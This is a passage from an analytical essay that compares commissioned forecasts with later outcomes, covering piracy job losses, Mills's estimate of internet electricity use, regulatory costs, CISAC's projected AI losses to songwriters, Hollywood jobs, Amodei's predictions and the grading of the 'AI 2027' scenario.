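*Piracy and Jobs in Europe*, a critique the Social Science Research Council wrote at the request of digital rights groups, traces the consultants' method to Stephen Siwek's US studies. The consultants thanked Siwek for his support.

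Nobody can count the jobs lost to piracy by 2015, because statistics don't record jobs that never existed. But TERA published a follow-up study in 2014, so its forecast for the first few years can be compared with its own later estimate. According to Infojustice, the follow-up estimated losses from 2008 to 2011 at €27.1–39.7 billion and between 64,089 and 955,125 jobs. The last number is probably a misprint, because the higher money figure is less than one and a half times the lower one. A similar ratio for jobs would make the higher figure about 95,000.

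| 2008 to 2011 | Forecast in 2010 | Estimate in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | €56–64bn | €27–40bn |
| Additional jobs lost | 165,000–304,000 | 64,000 to about 95,000 |

The two studies may define the money slightly differently, but on either measure the losses were running at roughly half the forecast or less. A change in the law is unlikely to explain the gap, since the comparison ends only a year after the forecast came out. The follow-up still repeated the 2015 totals. To reach even the lower total, Europe would have had to lose jobs to piracy about three or four times as fast in the next four years as in the previous three.

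### Half of America's electricity

In May 1999 Mark Mills published a report for the Greening Earth Society, which the coal-focused Western Fuels Association funded. He and Peter Huber summarized it in *Forbes* under the title "Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming" (RMI, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). Mills claimed that the internet used 8 percent of American electricity in 1998 and the whole digital economy used 13 percent. He expected the digital economy's share to reach half within a decade.

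Researchers could check the claim about 1998 immediately. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where they had them. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), they reduced his estimate for the internet by a factor of about eight, to around 1 percent. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000), Koomey pointed out that Mills allowed 1,000 watts for a computer and monitor that used 150 to 200. Koomey estimated that running and manufacturing all office, telecommunications and network equipment accounted for about 3 percent of electricity use.

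A comparison with the trend would also have raised doubts. For the digital economy's share of electricity use to rise from 13 percent to half in ten years, total demand would have had to grow by 5.7 percent a year, even if all other use had stayed flat. Electricity sales had grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1995, more slowly than in the decade before, although internet use had soared.

By 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of American electricity, according to Trellis' *Jonathan Koomey*. That figure excludes computers in homes and offices, but they would have had to use another 48 percent for Mills's projection of 50 percent to be right.

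The critics had interests too, since the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution from coal, paid for the rebuttal. But the funding hardly mattered, because anyone with a power meter could check a computer's consumption. Koomey accused Mills of a "willful" series of errors, all of which made electricity use look larger. Errors that all go one way are good evidence of bias, though not of intent. People still retell this case because the forecast failed so badly, so it is weak evidence about energy forecasts in general.

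### What regulations turned out to cost

Studies of regulation avoid some of that selection by looking at many rules together. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts were too high for 12 and too low for 6. Often the rule had reduced emissions by less than officials expected, which lowered its cost but probably also its benefits.

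Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 further comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, 10 of the 22 benefit estimates were too high by at least 25 percent, six were roughly right and six were too low. So a campaigner who cites this research to dismiss the projected cost of an AI law should be equally doubtful about the law's projected benefits.

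Businesses dispute the finding on costs. After an interim EPA review of its own rules suggested that the agency had overestimated their costs, AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) said that builders had experienced the exact opposite. AGC has an interest in high estimates. But an agency that wants to pass a rule has no obvious reason to exaggerate its cost, so the usual explanations for its overestimates are innocent. Firms find cheaper ways to comply, officials soften a rule after estimating its cost, and some laws encourage officials to estimate the maximum cost.

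Counting how many forecasts were too high can mislead. Suppose an agency forecasts that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Nine cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million. The total is $1 billion, exactly as forecast, even though nine of the ten forecasts were too high. Anyone scoring forecasts therefore needs to compare the totals as well as count the misses.

### Songwriters' royalties since 2023

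PMP Strategy projected for CISAC that AI will take 24 percent of music creators' revenue in 2028. It also forecast royalties without AI, and readers can already compare that baseline with two years of actual results.

CISAC's member societies collected €13.1 billion for all kinds of creative work in 2023 (GEMA, *Global creators’ royalties up 7.6% to new high of EUR13.1 billion*) and €13.97 billion in 2024 (CISAC, *Global Collections Report 2025*, 2025). Collections rose 11.3 percent to €15.5 billion in 2025 (Schlinger, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, 2026). About 52 percent of that rise came from counting a new member, The MLC, which collects songwriters' royalties from American streaming services. Excluding The MLC, collections grew by a little over 5 percent.

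The table covers only music. It assumes that PMP's forecast grows steadily between 2023 and 2028, and that all of The MLC's money, about €0.8 billion, is digital.

| Music royalties | 2023 | 2025, PMP's path without AI | 2025, actual | 2025, actual without The MLC | 2028, after PMP's AI losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | €4.5bn | €5.3bn | €6.6bn | €5.8bn | €4.8bn |
| TV and radio | €3.4bn | €3.4bn | €3.3bn | €3.3bn | €2.7bn |
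| Live and background | €3.1bn | €3.5bn | €3.9bn | €3.9bn | €3.3bn |
| All music | €11.8bn | €13.3bn | €14.0bn | €13.2bn | €12.0bn |

CISAC seems to have revised or reclassified some live income since 2023, so the total is the safest comparison. Excluding The MLC, the total almost exactly matches PMP's projection for a world without generative AI. PMP's projected cumulative loss of €10 billion by 2028 implies that AI should have cost songwriters about €1 billion in 2025, but there is no sign of that loss yet.

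This doesn't prove that AI has cost them nothing. Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports* attributes part of the digital growth in 2024 to higher subscription prices. If PMP's baseline didn't include those price increases, royalties without AI might have been higher still. Most of the projected loss also comes after 2025.

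PMP's assumption that AI music will earn 20 percent of streaming revenue by 2028 looks weaker. The streaming service Deezer published figures in October 2026 with its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of the tracks it receives on peak days, but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. That share would have to grow 7 to 20 times larger to reach 20 percent in two years.

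Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their share of streams may be higher on other services. But Deezer also found that up to 85 percent of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so their share of real listening was even smaller. Quoting only the upload figure would make it look as if AI already had half the market.

CISAC also made its projection conditional on "an unchanged regulatory framework". If lawmakers require AI companies to pay for the works they train on, as CISAC wants, and the losses stay small, CISAC can say that its warning worked.

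### Hollywood's 203,800 jobs

CVL Economics projected for the Animation Guild and its partners that AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. It is the only AI labor projection discussed here that has reached its target date. No official statistic can show whether it was right, because employment figures count people in work, while CVL counted jobs that managers expected to consolidate, replace or eliminate.

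A fall in Hollywood employment wouldn't confirm the projection either. CVL did its survey in November and December 2023, as the industry was emerging from long strikes by writers and actors, so the starting point was abnormal. Studios also cut jobs when they make fewer shows or move filming abroad.

The 203,800 figure is commonly misread as the number of people who would lose their jobs, a reading that can be roughly checked. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers in all American industries attributed about 197,000 announced cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025 and the first 11 months of 2026 combined. For that reading to be right, entertainment alone would have had to lose more jobs than that. The count misses freelancers and posts that employers leave empty, but entertainment is so much smaller than the whole economy that these omissions are unlikely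 to explain the difference.

The projection could still be right by CVL's own definition. Someone would have to ask managers the same questions again to find out, and that would be a cheap way for the unions to show that the original survey was sound.

### Google's £400 billion and Amodei's warnings

Google's projection for Britain is for 2030. If the gain had grown by the same amount each year from 2023, it would have reached about £170 billion a year by 2026, or roughly 6 percent of the economy. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity at their firms. If the gain started slowly, the shortfall so far would be smaller, but growth would then have to be very fast to reach Google's figure by 2030.

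Public First has in effect assessed its own adoption assumption by saying that the 2023 model assumed much faster adoption than the government expects. It still stands by its estimate of the effect's eventual size, which remains untested.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI might be writing essentially all code within about a year. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was roughly right about AI writing the code. The prediction was wrong if it meant that programmers would no longer be needed.

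The forecasting group AI Futures Project tracks the stricter version. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI had not yet reached that point. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that programmers at leading companies were working about twice as fast with AI, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain.

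Amodei also predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers in exposed occupations grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026. At that rate it would reach 35 percent by mid-2030, which would be a serious loss but well short of half, and AI may be only part of the cause. Unemployment among the most exposed workers had risen by less than one percentage point since 2022.

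### The "AI 2027" scenario

The AI Futures Project published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own development and far surpassing people by the end of 2027, with a real danger of catastrophe. The authors want governments to prepare for this, so they have an interest in people taking it seriously. But unlike most interested parties, they made numerical predictions for specific dates and later graded them.

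In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Some were much further off than others:

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
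| Leading company's valuation reaches $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, and the group averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent. The group had a sensible reason for preferring the lowest figure, which made its own scenario look less accurate.

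By August 2026 the group put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out some of the older predictions, including the coding score, which the scenario had missed badly, and predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

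The scenario was less accurate on politics. It predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies under state direction by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign of this. The scenario's biggest error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI.

Forecasters' grades of their own predictions should be checked by outsiders. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each of the scenario's predictions one of six grades and shows the relevant evidence. A FutureSearch forecaster's assessment is more persuasive because it goes against his own forecast. FutureSearch's forecasters studied the scenario's models before publication and expected slower progress, but a year later he wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

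Another scenario with dates has been less accurate about revenue. A scorecard called *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a 2024 essay of the same name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He had sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year by this stage, but the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. The scorecard leaves open his main prediction, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

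### Predicting abilities and predicting effects

Capability forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, usually measured by a test score, while impact forecasts are about what will happen to sales, jobs, public opinion or deaths as a result. The survey of 421 forecasters covered both. In the table, relative error compares their median forecast with an assumption of no change.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Relative error |
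|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.56 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

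The forecasters beat a forecast of "no change" on every test, which was an easy standard when scores were rising fast. On public concern, they did about eight times worse than that forecast. Most were early in AI careers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of extremely bad results from very advanced AI. They may have expected the public to come to share their worries. But they didn't exaggerate every effect, since they underestimated revenue by almost half.

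Other forecasters have been too cautious about capabilities. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel on epidemics expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records a similar error by one forecaster, who appears to have been 80 percent confident that AI wouldn't play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old by the end of the year. By June a Claude model had finished such a game in about 50 hours. That single forecast has a Brier score of 0.64.

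Parry and colleagues' panel erred in the opposite direction on Active Site's laboratory trial, expecting about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as did. People who underestimate how well a model will do on a test can still overestimate how much it will help its users, because success in the laboratory also depends on the novices' manual skill, equipment and patience.

Past capability forecasts have scored well, which makes it more plausible that AI will soon be able to do a given office task. Those scores give much less support to projections that go on to estimate how many office workers will lose their jobs or how much the economy will grow.

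### Which camps have a record

It takes about 100 resolved yes-or-no forecasts to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time from someone tossing a coin. Even with the 69 forecasts in the State of AI Report, the measured accuracy rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. No camp that commissions AI projections has close to 100 resolved claims about AI's economic effects.

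Labor groups have the smallest track record to judge. The period CVL's projection covered has ended, but no measure can show whether it was right, and the Senate staff's projection of 97 million jobs can't be checked until about 2035. Rights holders have a poor record on piracy projections, but their AI projections run to 2028. Most of the AI companies' growth projections run to 2030 or later, and the companies may have replaced them by then.

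Safety groups have the most graded claims because of "AI 2027", but nearly all of these concern capabilities, money or politics. The groups' estimates of catastrophe remain almost untested. The graded claims also come from a single scenario, so one mistaken assumption about the speed of progress would make many of them wrong together.
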